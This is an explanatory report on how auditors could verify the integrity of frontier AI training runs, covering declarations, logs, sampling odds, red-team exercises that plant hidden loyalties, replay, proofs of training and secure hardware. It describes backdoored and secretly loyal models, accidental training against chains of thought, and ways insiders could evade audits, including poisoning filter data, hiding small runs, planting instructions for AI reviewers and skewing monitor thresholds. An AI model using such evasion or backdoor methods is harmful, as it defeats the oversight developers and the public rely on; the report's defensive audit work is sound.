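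Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes another such error, in the training of Opus 4.6. It affected less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Reasoning had also reached the scoring process for the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. Redwood, which studies the control of AI systems, guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

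OpenAI made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, graders had access to the reasoning during part of several models' training, including in 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found this by building an automatic detector and running it on past training runs.

A declaration that said only "we do not train against chains of thought" would probably not have exposed any of this, because the people who signed it would have believed it. The list of scorer inputs in line 5 of the sample would have done better. To fill it in, somebody has to find out what each environment passes to its scorer, and an auditor can then compare the list with the logs.

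Redwood thinks that reading 100 random samples of what the scorers received would probably have caught the 8% error, provided that the reader knew what to look for. The chance that 100 random episodes include none of the affected 8% is about 0.02%. For the smaller error, 100 samples would include an affected one no more than about 1% of the time, and the auditor would need roughly 30,000 samples for a 95% chance. A program could instead compare every logged input with the declared fields, but it might miss reasoning that had ended up inside a field with an unrelated name. To cover this case, Redwood proposes changing only the chain of thought and checking whether the score changes.

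Redwood estimates that Anthropic would have needed a couple of person-weeks to set up a reliable process for catching such environments before training. It also notes that Anthropic's safety argument did not rely much on readable reasoning, and it does not consider these incidents typical of the company's safety work. For Opus 4, the declaration would have helped in a different way, because Anthropic would have had to decide what its rule was before it could write the line.

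The OpenAI case also shows why developers should declare exceptions in absolute numbers. OpenAI kept the scale of its reinforcement learning secret as commercially sensitive, and Redwood's reviewer considered this the most important fact missing from its account. The reviewer guessed the training might have involved ten trillion tokens. If so, 1.5% would be 150 billion tokens, which could be enough for even weak pressure to matter. On balance, the reviewer accepted OpenAI's conclusion that the damage was probably small. But the published evidence would not have convinced a reader who assumed the company had reported selectively. An auditor who had seen the real figure could have given that reader some assurance without publishing it.

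All of these were accidents that the developers disclosed themselves. The cases are better evidence that declarations catch carelessness than that they catch sabotage, because someone who wanted a grader to reward loyalty to a particular person would look for a part of the process that the declaration describes vaguely.

### Formats that already exist

The European Commission published a Model Documentation Form in July 2025 as part of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The form has fields for the model's architecture, the main design choices in training, the types and origins of the data, and the computing power and energy used. Companies that sign the code commit to keeping the form up to date, and parts of it are for regulators or for businesses that build on the model. However, the form works at the level of categories, so a developer could truthfully enter "web crawling" and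 "synthetic data" as sources without giving an auditor any specific file to check. The form also does not cover individual approvals or exceptions.

A bill of materials is much closer to the annexes in the sample. In software, it is a machine-readable list of a program's components, which lets a company quickly check whether it uses one that turns out to be dangerous. The two main open standards, CycloneDX and SPDX, also cover machine-learning models and datasets, and both allow a hash for each item. Software could generate much of the list. But a bill of materials is an inventory designed for software supply chains, so a developer would probably have to add its own fields for what each grader sees, who approved a change and what went wrong.

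OpenAI has proposed safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A declaration only supplies facts, while a safety case uses facts to argue for a conclusion. If the facts are wrong, the argument fails, however well constructed it is. An auditor can usually say whether a dataset was on a list, but experts may disagree about whether the evidence shows that a model is "acceptably safe".

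OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. Some of its recommendations could be included in a declaration as written, such as hiding the model's reasoning from automated graders and keeping transcripts of AI agents' actions in storage that nobody can overwrite. Others, such as investing heavily in the isolated environments where models train, are too vague to attest to without a figure or a test. The recommendations mainly address models that misbehave, and would need rules on approvals to do much about a disloyal employee.

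By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's advisory group may take part in these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Each review would be a convenient time for OpenAI to close the change log, hash it and sign a declaration. The review before internal use matters more for training integrity, because a model in internal use can help build the next one.

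## What auditors could inspect and how they would test it

To check a developer's signed declaration, an auditor needs evidence, and nearly all of it is stored on the developer's own computers. The table lists the main types of record and the people who could most easily falsify each one.

| Evidence | Tampering it could reveal | Who could falsify it | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and filters | Poisoned examples, undeclared sources, a weakened filter | Data engineers, outside suppliers, anyone who can write to the storage | Write-once storage, a second person's approval, regular re-hashing |
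| Code and commit history | A condition or an extra data file slipped into the training code | Repository administrators, who can rewrite the history | Changes signed with each author's own key, and a copy outside the developer's control |
| Reward code and environments | Scores that favour a person or company | The researchers and suppliers who build them | Saved transcripts with their original scores |
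| Run logs | Undeclared runs, or a restart from the wrong checkpoint | Cluster administrators | Immediate copying to a system they cannot edit |
| Access and approval logs | Unexplained access to data or filters, and late or missing approvals | Administrators of the login system, and executives who can give them orders | Comparison with staff and building records that another department keeps |
| Intermediate checkpoints | A model swap, or the stage at which a behaviour appeared | Anyone who can write to the weight storage | Signed hashes that an outsider receives as the developer saves each checkpoint |
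| Internal messages and interviews | Orders, pressure and motives | Anyone willing to lie, delete messages or speak only in person | Automatic retention, and separate interviews with people the auditor chooses |

### What the records can reveal

The stored training data are probably the easiest of these to protect. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping copies in several distant places and rehashing them periodically, so that an attacker would have to alter every copy. But if a supplier delivers poisoned examples, write-once storage will preserve them and the hashes will still match. Reading the examples may not reveal the problem either, because Banerjee and Aarne cite "inductive backdoors", in which neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour has to appear anywhere in the training data.

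Some filters learn from examples what to reject, so an attacker could corrupt them by poisoning those examples, without changing the filters' code. The developer would then run the official filter, with the correct hash, and it would let the wrong text through. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing the filtering stages among separate teams, so that insiders cannot learn the whole system. They accept that this slows the work and leaves full knowledge with a few researchers. The auditor would also depend on those researchers to explain how the stages fit together.

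The commit history contains the code that staff approved, but an engineer could edit a copy on the cluster and run that instead. The auditor should therefore compare the hash of the program that each run loaded with the hash of the approved version. A mismatch needs an explanation, though it doesn't prove tampering.

Run logs and access logs are most useful together. If the run log lists a dataset that the declaration omits, the access log may show who copied it to the cluster and whether that person had any reason to work on the run. Auditors can also find patterns across entries, such as two researchers who approve only each other's runs.

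With saved checkpoints, an auditor can work out when a behaviour appeared. Suppose a model favours a certain company and the developer has kept 64 checkpoints. The auditor tests one in the middle, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats. Six tests are enough to find the interval in which the behaviour appeared, if the test is reliable and the behaviour persisted once it appeared. The auditor then has a few days of data and code changes to read instead of several months.

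A chief executive who wants a secret loyalty planted in a model may give the order in person, so that no system records it. Internal messages might still show its effects, such as a request to hurry an approval or a question about why a dataset has no owner. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at the higher assurance levels to have continuous access to relevant internal communications about safety and security.

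*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's AI projects. It treats interviews and whistleblower programmes as separate layers of verification, and considers both relatively simple, with precedents in other fields, but of unclear effectiveness. Interviews depend on whether accomplices can lie undetected, and whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. An auditor can improve the chance of catching a lie by choosing whom to interview, interviewing them one at a time, and asking two people to describe the same meeting.

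Where AI systems do much of the research, Forethought recommends logging their use and reviewing the logs for attempts to insert a loyalty. An executive's instructions to an AI agent would then be on record, unless the executive had access to an unlogged copy. Forethought suggests allowing access to models without safeguards only through an interface that logs and monitors their use.

### Keeping the records out of reach

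Administrators can often edit the logs of the systems they run. A write-once drive prevents this because entries cannot be changed once they are written. But the developer still owns the drive and could replace it. The daily hashes of the change log would expose the replacement but could not restore the original entries, so the developer could also leave a full encrypted copy with an outside custodian and give the key to the board's audit committee.

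Omissions are harder to prevent, because a storage system can protect only the entries that someone wrote. The best defence is to record the same event in several systems that different people run. A training job leaves traces in the scheduler, the storage system, the network and the power supply. A cluster administrator might delete the scheduler's entry but would need help to remove the rest. This defence works only if no single manager controls all the systems.

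### Repeating the developer's work

An auditor would normally begin with a walkthrough of one run, as in the approval rule example, and then inspect the documents for other runs. Re-performance, in which the auditor repeats a step and compares the results, gives stronger evidence.

Reward code is a good candidate for inspection because scoring an answer takes far less compute than training a model. The auditor runs the declared scoring code on 1,000 saved transcripts and compares the new scores with the old ones. If they differ, either the training run used different code or somebody changed the transcripts. A grader that is itself a language model may score the same transcript slightly differently each time, so the auditor has to allow for some variation. The auditor can then replace one company's name with a competitor's in each transcript and score it again. A consistent gap would expose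 a biased reward even if the developer had declared the code correctly. Because repeating the training takes much more compute, an auditor would probably replay only short segments of it.

The auditor can test a filter with planted samples, as Banerjee and Aarne propose, by mixing malicious documents into the incoming data and counting how many get through. The data engineers must not know which documents were planted, or someone could block those specific documents. The auditor also needs a list of the documents' hashes so that, before training, the developer can remove any that got through.

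If a filter rejects all of 300 planted documents, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 99% of similar text. To support a figure of 99.9%, the filter would have to reject about 3,000 documents without a miss. The larger test is worthwhile because an attacker would need ten times as much poisoned text to defeat the better filter. Even a perfect result applies only to text that resembles the samples, not to subtler kinds of poisoned data.

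### Accounting for the computing power

Re-performance works only on runs that the auditor knows about. To detect undeclared runs, the auditor can compare the computing power the developer had with the amount its declared runs used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how an operator would argue that too few chip operations remain unverified for a violation to have taken place.

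Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Declared runs and other declared work account for 6.35 million of these, and idle time and repairs for 790,000. That leaves 60,000 chip-hours, or 0.8%, unexplained. A secret run on 2,000 chips for ten days would have needed 480,000 chip-hours, so it could not have fit into that gap. But a fine-tuning run on 64 chips for ten hours needs only 640, so more than 90 such runs could have fit.

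A dishonest developer could also free up computing power for undeclared work by overstating how much its declared runs needed. The auditor can repeat part of a run to see how long it should take, but Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem how to estimate the efficiency a given cluster should achieve on a given task. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes another approach, limiting the connections between groups of chips so that a group can't take part in a large training run, however inefficient the declared work is. A small fine-tuning run could still fit inside one group.

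For small runs, matching individual jobs is more useful than adding up hours. The auditor checks every job in the scheduler's records against the developer's list of runs and experiments, which reveals any missing job, whatever its size. Somebody might disguise a training run as a test, so the auditor should also look at what each job produced. A test that saved a new set of weights would need explaining. Somebody could also copy the weights and train them on rented chips elsewhere, which would leave no extra job in the cluster's records. The access logs might still record the weights leaving and returning, and the new checkpoint would have no declared parent.

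An auditor who does not trust the scheduler's records needs an independent measurement of the data centre, such as its electricity use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on the electricity supply to a whole data centre. When the operator did not try to hide large training runs, their method detected at least 96% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the best hiding strategy they found, it still detected at least 87% of runs over a day. But the method is designed to detect one dominant run and treats small fine-tuning runs as background, and nobody has yet tested it on measurements from a real data centre.

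A sensor on a single chip can pick up much shorter sessions. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, mixed 188 training episodes, some only about five seconds long, with the ordinary work of answering requests. The monitor detected them all, typically within three seconds. Kimpson tested one chip and a very small model, so this is far from a working system for a large cluster. Total power consumption is less informative. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that total power alone sets only a loose limit on how much computing could be hidden.

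These power-based methods are meant to detect training that the operator has declared as something else. This also limits their use, especially against secret loyalties, because a poisoned run on a cluster openly used for training may draw the same power as a normal one.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a developer declares 2,000 post-training runs in a year. The auditor picks 60 at random and finds the approvals, hashes and scores in order every time. If a share *p* of all the runs contains an exception, the chance of 60 clean results is approximately

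(1 − *p*)⁶⁰

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 4.9% of the runs, or about 97, contain an exception.

That is useful evidence about routine compliance. If engineers had skipped the approval in one run out of ten, a sample of 60 would almost certainly have included at least one case. But a single run can be enough to plant a loyalty in a model, and a sample of 60 from 2,000 runs has a 3% chance of including that run. Auditors would have to examine 1,900 runs to raise the chance to 95%.

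Even 3% overstates the chance of catching the tampering, because the auditor must also recognise the tampered run. Whoever planted the loyalty may have obtained a proper approval and given the files innocent names, in which case an auditor who looked only for missing approvals would pass the run.

Auditors are more likely to catch tampering if they choose runs by risk, giving more attention to emergency launches and late changes before a release than to abandoned experiments. If only 150 of the 2,000 runs contributed to the released model, the auditor could use the checkpoint hashes to confirm that no others did, then examine all 150. The auditor should still add some runs at random, since a careful insider would avoid the types of run that auditors usually select. Even with these measures, sampling can't reliably detect a single deliberate act.

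### Reviewing every run

A simple program can check all 2,000 runs and find every missing approval and mismatched hash. An AI reviewer could also read the data, code changes and transcripts from each run, compare them with the run's stated purpose, and refer anything odd to a person.

If such a reviewer flagged 90% of tampered runs and 2% of honest ones, it would raise about 40 false alarms in the year, few enough for people to investigate. A single tampered run would have a 90% chance of reaching them instead of 3%. These rates are invented, and the real ones could be much worse. The loyalty examples that an AI monitor found in Lamerton and Roger's work were blatant, and a skilled attacker would test the tampered data against similar monitors first.

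The reviewer may also be compromised, particularly if a developer uses its own latest model, which might have the same loyalty as the model in training. Tampered files might contain instructions to any AI system that reads them. The auditor could use a different developer's model instead. A developer may not want a competitor's model to read its training records, but the auditor could run an open-weight model on separate machines. That model might be weaker, and two models trained on similar public data could share blind spots.

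The auditor can test the reviewer by adding records of runs that contain deliberate tampering. Kimpson's experiment is a warning about such tests. Its power monitor learned what permitted work looked like from reference recordings. When those recordings had one kind of gap, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. A test with known training exposed the fault when the monitor flagged only 0.17% of that training.

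Kimpson then added a little training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold, as a dishonest operator might. Eighteen extra samples among 340 were enough to make the monitor miss one form of hidden training completely. This time the test did not expose the fault, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of the known training. An AI reviewer that learned what was normal from a developer's past runs could have the same weakness if somebody had tampered with a few of those runs. The auditor's test cases therefore need to include both subtle and obvious tampering.

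### Trying to plant a hidden goal

An authorised exercise can test the staff, software and records together. A red team tries to give a model a hidden goal, and auditors try to find it. Forethought wants the setting to be as realistic as possible, so that the exercise tests a developer's safeguards, security and audits at once.

Banerjee and Aarne would divide the exercise between intelligence agencies and security firms, because few teams are good at both breaking into networks and corrupting models. The security firms would be given some access at the start and would work on copies of the training systems, since attacking a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether the copies would be realistic enough.

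Their doubt seems justified, since a copy wouldn't test how a busy employee with 40 approvals waiting handles a request. One compromise would be to send harmless unauthorised changes, such as an unapproved file of recipes, through the real approval system and keep the harmful ones on isolated equipment. Pretraining is harder. Banerjee and Aarne don't know how to run an exercise there, because the planted behaviour might not survive post-training, and if it did, the developer might have to start again.

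The exercise needs strict rules, partly because it gives a real attacker an excuse. An insider whom the auditors caught could claim to be part of the red team. Sensible rules would include the following:

- The board's audit committee authorises the exercise, so that a chief executive under suspicion does not control it.
- Before it begins, the red team gives an outsider a sealed list of its members and the changes they plan to make.
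- The auditors receive some untouched models and do not know how many the red team has altered.
- Afterwards, somebody independent confirms that the altered models and data have not entered the ancestry of any real product.

Banerjee and Aarne propose giving the attackers full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time in the first rounds. Later rounds would remove these advantages one by one, to establish the minimum level of security at which defenders can detect and block an attack. At least one round should give the red team a chief executive's powers, including demanding exceptions and choosing who approves them. Otherwise, the exercise would not test the threat Forethought worries about most, which is an insider with these powers.

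The main measure of success is the share of insertions that the auditors find, but it means little without the share of untouched models that they wrongly flag. In the UK sandbagging game, the auditors wrongly flagged all three untouched models. The results should also include how long detection took, whether it came before the model's release, and which record provided the first lead. If the access logs never provide one, the developer may be logging the wrong events, or nobody may be reading the logs.

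A handful of insertions can't support a strong claim. If auditors find ten out of ten, they can be 95% confident only that they would find at least 74% of similar attempts. To be equally confident of finding at least 95%, they would need about 59 insertions without a miss.

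## Cryptographic and hardware checks on a training run

Line 6 of the sample declaration claims that the declared code, data and settings turned one checkpoint into another. Approvals and access logs can't establish this, because they record what people did rather than what the computers calculated. An auditor could repeat the calculation, but repeating a whole frontier run would cost about as much as the original training, so researchers have looked for cheaper checks. An auditor can repeat a few randomly chosen pieces of the run, the chips can keep their own records, or the developer can supply a mathematical proof that is quick to verify.

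### Commit first, replay later

During the run, the developer saves checkpoints and sends the auditor a hash of each one, along with hashes of the data, code and settings. These hashes commit the developer to a single account of the run. The auditor then randomly chooses segments to check, where a segment is the training between two saved checkpoints. The auditor waits until it has the hashes because a dishonest developer who knew the segments in advance could train honestly in those and cheat in the others. For each segment, the developer hands over the starting checkpoint and the data, and the auditor confirms that they match the hashes. The auditor then trains for the same number of steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

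Storage limits how many checkpoints the developer can keep. To restart training from a checkpoint, the auditor needs both the weights and the running averages kept by the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights). A common arrangement uses 14 bytes per weight: two for the weight, four for a more precise copy and eight for two running averages. Each checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights therefore takes up 14 terabytes (TB). The options for a run of 100,000 steps are listed below.

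| Steps between checkpoints | Segments | Storage | Cost of replaying one segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1.4 million TB | 0.001% of the run |
| 100 | 1,000 | 14,000 TB | 0.1% of the run |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,400 TB | 1% of the run |

Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint every thousand steps, dividing the run into 100 segments, and tampers with one of them. An auditor who replays *k* segments at random has a *k*/100 chance of catching it. Twenty replays give a 20% chance and use 20% of the original run's compute. Shorter segments don't improve the chance of detection for the same compute, because a segment a tenth as long takes a tenth of the compute to replay but is also a tenth as likely to be the one tampered with.

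Random replay is much more likely to catch widespread tampering. If the developer altered ten of the 100 segments, 20 replays would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. Like random sampling of approvals, random replay is weak against isolated tampering, and choosing segments by risk helps in the same way.

### Why an honest replay doesn't match

Even if nobody cheated, the auditor's weights will usually differ slightly from the developer's. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

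Developers train models on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips, which split a long sum into thousands of parallel parts. Different chips combine the parts in different orders, which can change the result. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), even the same hardware can give different results if it schedules the work differently. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice, and different chips draw different random numbers from the same seed.

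Jia, Yaghini and colleagues measured how these differences build up in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which introduced the replay method. Their purpose was to settle disputes over who owns a model, not to audit training. Whoever trained the model can produce its training history, while a thief who copied the weights should be unable to fabricate one without doing at least as much computing as the original training took.

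Researchers trained image classifiers, then replayed the training from the same starting weights with the data in the same order. They measured the replay's error as the distance between its weights and the original's, expressed as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained models. The error was 0.1% after one step and about 96% after a whole run of the smaller classifier, so the replay ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. A "deterministic mode" in the training software reduced the smaller classifier's error to 57%, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It did not help with the larger classifier.

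An auditor therefore has to restart from saved checkpoints and accept a small mismatch. Let *W*₀ be the checkpoint at the start of a segment, *W* the developer's checkpoint at the end and *Ŵ* the auditor's result. One test accepts the segment if

‖*Ŵ* − *W*‖ ÷ ½(‖*Ŵ* − *W*₀‖ + ‖*W* − *W*₀‖) < *ε*

The gap between the two results must be small compared with how far training moved the weights. The right tolerance *ε* for this gap depends on the chips, the model, the data and the length of the segment, so the auditor has to measure it by replaying honest segments several times. A developer has an incentive to favor a large tolerance because any tampering that moves the weights by less than *ε* will pass.

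### Tying the run to its data

Proof of learning protects a model's owner against a thief who wants to save effort. An auditor of a frontier developer has a harder problem, because the developer may use any feasible amount of computing power to hide what a model was trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls the solution to this problem a proof of training data. Researchers had already defeated some of the early schemes, and the paper's protocol was designed to withstand the published attacks.

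It takes away most of the developer's freedom to choose random numbers. Training uses them to set the starting weights and to shuffle the data, and software generates them from a seed. Under the protocol, the developer must compute the seed *s* from the data:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ‖ *H*(*d*₂) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*d*ₐ) ‖ *r*)

Here *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the training documents, hashed and joined end to end as in the change log. Changing one letter in one document produces different starting weights and a different data order, so a developer can't easily finish a run and then present another dataset as its source. The number *r* lets the developer try several seeds for the same data, with about 4.3 billion available if *r* is 32 bits long. An auditor worried about backdoors hidden in the random numbers, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' proof, could insist on supplying *r*.

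The protocol also includes a test for every segment. Choi and colleagues found that a language model fits text it has just seen better than similar text it hasn't, and that this advantage then fades. The auditor takes 1% of the documents from each segment and checks that the advantage appears at the declared checkpoint. This uses about 1.3% as much computing power as the training itself. The test worked on models of up to a billion weights, and the effect was clearer in larger models.

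The memorisation test can reveal invented checkpoints and skipped data, but not undeclared additions, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to look for. In one simulation, the researchers added 5% undeclared computer code to a single segment. The test missed it, but the weights had moved suspiciously far, and replaying the segment exposed the change.

A backdoor may need much less data. Most steps in the OPEN-1B run processed 4.7 million tokens. At that rate, a 1,000-step segment contains 4.7 billion tokens, and the 250 poisoned documents that Banerjee and Aarne cite would make up less than 0.01% of it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't yet detect backdoors inserted with small amounts of data or small changes to the weights. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts become training data that nobody can hash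 in advance.

The auditor needs hardware that can reproduce segments of the run, and even 1% of a frontier model's training takes a lot of computation. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could rerun the chosen segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints much more often. The auditor would then choose one of these shorter segments, and the process would repeat until a segment is small enough for the auditor to check independently. However, the auditor checks a smaller share of the original segment with each round.

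### Making a run exactly repeatable

If an honest replay matched the original run bit for bit, the auditor would not have to allow a tolerance that a dishonest developer could exploit. Comparing two hashes would reveal even the smallest undeclared change in a replayed segment.

Reproducing a training run on a different kind of machine is harder than switching on deterministic mode, which guarantees the same result only on the same kind of machine. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the documentation of the widely used PyTorch software does not guarantee identical results across different chips or software versions. It also describes an earlier method that reproduced seven models exactly, one of them commercial, by recording and replaying the sources of randomness. Another approach, which *Hawkeye* attributes to Srivastava and colleagues (2024), rounds intermediate results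 so that small differences don't accumulate.

OPEN-1B, from the company Gensyn, is the most complete example. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every chip and fixes the other rounding choices. It computes each random number from the seed and a position, so the number doesn't depend on how many chips share the work. It also keeps the training data in the same order even if a chip fails and the team has to rearrange the cluster. Gensyn published a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone with suitable consumer hardware can replay a single step and check the result.

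The reproducible software ran about five times slower than an optimised PyTorch version on the same 48 GPUs, and computing a hash at every step slowed it further. Training took 27.8 days, but would have taken about four at the speed measured for PyTorch. Gensyn expects to remove most of the slowdown from hashing by doing it on the GPUs. It had already chosen lower-precision arithmetic to limit the overall slowdown, which left the model with somewhat larger prediction errors than the PyTorch version.

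A fivefold slowdown would have stretched Olmo 3's pretraining from 44 days to more than seven months, which no frontier developer would accept voluntarily. Its supervised fine-tuning would have gone from two days to ten. Since a small fine-tuning run is enough to plant a loyalty in a model, a developer could reasonably start by using exact replay for fine-tuning.

Exact replay doesn't remove the need for sampling. Checking all 80,957 steps of OPEN-1B means repeating the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each verify a few steps. A developer that keeps its data and weights secret can't recruit the public for this, so its auditor would again have to choose which steps to check.

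### Checking updates while they happen

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids most of the storage by replaying updates during the run, while the information this requires is still in memory. For every update, the software records a hash of the data and a fingerprint of the weights before and after. To make a fingerprint, it multiplies each block of weights by a fixed matrix, which condenses them into fewer numbers, and hashes the result. The fingerprint after one update must match the fingerprint before the next, so nobody can swap in another model between updates unnoticed. The software replays a random 1% of the updates and compares the results.

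On a language model with about two billion weights, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The record also lets an auditor check whether a given document was in the training data, which would help if someone later discovered a poisoned file online.

Checking 1% of updates gives about a 95% chance of discovering an undeclared change that affects 300 updates, but a 1% chance of discovering one confined to a single update. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of poisoning at levels known to work, but they spread the simulated attacks evenly through training and used only two GPUs for the largest model.

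The most important assumption in the fast version of the system is that the developer cannot alter or imitate the disguised code that signs the record, even though it runs on the developer's own machines. That may be adequate for the paper's main purpose of stopping researchers from making false claims in papers, but it is a weak defence against a chief executive who can assign a team of engineers to reverse-engineer the program. The paper's formal version uses cryptographic proofs instead, but the reported overheads are for the fast version.

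### Snapshots taken by the chips

All of these methods check runs that the developer has declared. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to detect undeclared runs as well. The chips' firmware (built-in software) would save copies of the weights in memory at random moments and record their hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce a training history that explains it, and the auditor would check that history by methods like those above. Inspectors would physically examine a random sample of chips to make sure that nobody had tampered with the logging. Governments would track chip sales so that a developer couldn't train on a secret supply.

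The scheme is designed for very large runs. Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days and that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a violation within a month. If a developer had 100,000 chips, inspectors would need about 60 inspections a year to catch a run of the size projected for an efficiently trained trillion-weight model, and about 24,300 a year to catch one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

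A loyalty planted by fine-tuning could take far less computing still. The earlier example used 64 chips for ten hours in a cluster of 10,000. If each chip takes one snapshot every ten days, there is about a 93% chance that at least one of the 64 records the run. But on average fewer than three chips would hold a record, and an inspector who examined 1,000 of the 10,000 would have only about a 23% chance of finding one. Shavit also considers a version in which each chip sends its hashes to a server that the inspectors trust. This would help much more with small runs because the inspectors would receive every snapshot, provided that the firmware reported them correctly.

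Shavit presents this as a design with unsolved problems. The firmware has to identify which part of the memory contains weights, and it can't easily distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and someone could secretly fine-tune a model on those.

### Proofs that need no replay

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For a training run, the statement might be "this declared procedure, run on the data with this hash, produced the weights with that hash". The developer's software turns the arithmetic of every step into equations and produces a proof that the hidden numbers satisfy them. The auditor can check the proof without redoing the training or seeing the data or weights. If the cryptography is sound, a false statement has almost no chance of passing,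 even if only one step is wrong. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training procedure stays visible, because the auditor has to know what the developer is proving.

Producing such a proof is slow. Liu and Sharma report that *zkDL* (2023), which describes itself as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep-learning training, needed up to a second per update for a network with 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes per step on VGG-11, an image network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years on one machine. Using more machines would shorten that time without reducing the total computation.

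One way to make the problem smaller is to prove only the fine-tuning, using a method that trains a small add-on called an adapter and leaves the large base model fixed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes this as the natural starting point. In the design from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails if the developer uses a sample that the agreed policy doesn't allow, skips or reorders an update, or changes a setting. This approach is useful against a loyalty planted late in training, but the proof doesn't cover anything that happened to the base model.

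Liang and colleagues prove a result about the finished checkpoint rather than the training. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves what score the model gets on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, much larger than any in the proofs of training above, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to verify. But the method only adds a guarantee to a black-box test, so a loyal model would pass unless the auditor happened to choose texts that bring out the loyalty.

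Opinions differ on how soon full proofs could reach frontier scale. *OVIG* (2026) describes current systems as costly and hard to deploy for routine training of large models. Liu and Sharma also judge them too slow, although they cite a 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang whose title calls zero-knowledge verification of frontier training "possible". Nothing in the mathematics rules out full proofs at that scale, but the published costs are still far more than a developer could absorb.

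### Signatures from secure hardware

Secure hardware could cover every step of training with much less overhead, if the auditor trusts the chip. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's administrator cannot read or alter. When the program starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the loaded software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends this protection to its GPUs and encrypts the connections between them. The same protection can help keep trade secrets confidential.

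The signature shows only which software started. To attest to training, that software would have to hash each data file as it loads it, train the model, hash the new checkpoint and sign a statement linking them all. The auditor would also have to read the program, because the hardware would sign it even if it contained an instruction to load an extra file.

The overhead can be small when a model answers requests. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for an 8-billion-weight model and almost none for a 70-billion-weight one. These figures don't carry over to training, because the chips constantly exchange large amounts of data during training. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) covers older GPUs that lack this protection, and describes running the whole training inside a secure processor as often impractical. In its method, the secure processor runs only a small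 trusted program, which recomputes random samples of the GPUs' work. This is the auditor's job in a replay, and the chance of catching a single altered step again depends on the share of the work recomputed.

The auditor must trust the manufacturer's keys and design. A developer that designs its own chips, as Google does, would largely be vouching for itself. The developer also houses the machines, and Shavit notes that hardware specialists generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to be able to defeat a chip's attestation. Most such attacks visibly damage the chip, so inspections could still deter them. Secure hardware is therefore a good defence against a junior engineer or a remote intruder, but only a moderate one against an executive who controls the data centre.

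### A true record of harmful data

Every method that checks a declared training run compares it with its record, and none can establish that the data were harmless. If the declared dataset contains examples that teach loyalty to a politician, an exact replay will confirm that the model learned from them. A reward program that slightly favours one company will also replay perfectly. Donaghy and colleagues likewise say that auditing OPEN-1B does not remove the model's biases.

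Cryptographic and hardware checks make it more useful to read the training data. Without them, an auditor could study every declared document and still miss the undeclared file that caused the problem. A complete proof of the run would rule out such a file, so an attacker would have to put poisoned data in the declared documents, where the auditor can look. Some of it would still get through, since subliminal learning and similar techniques use text that appears innocent.

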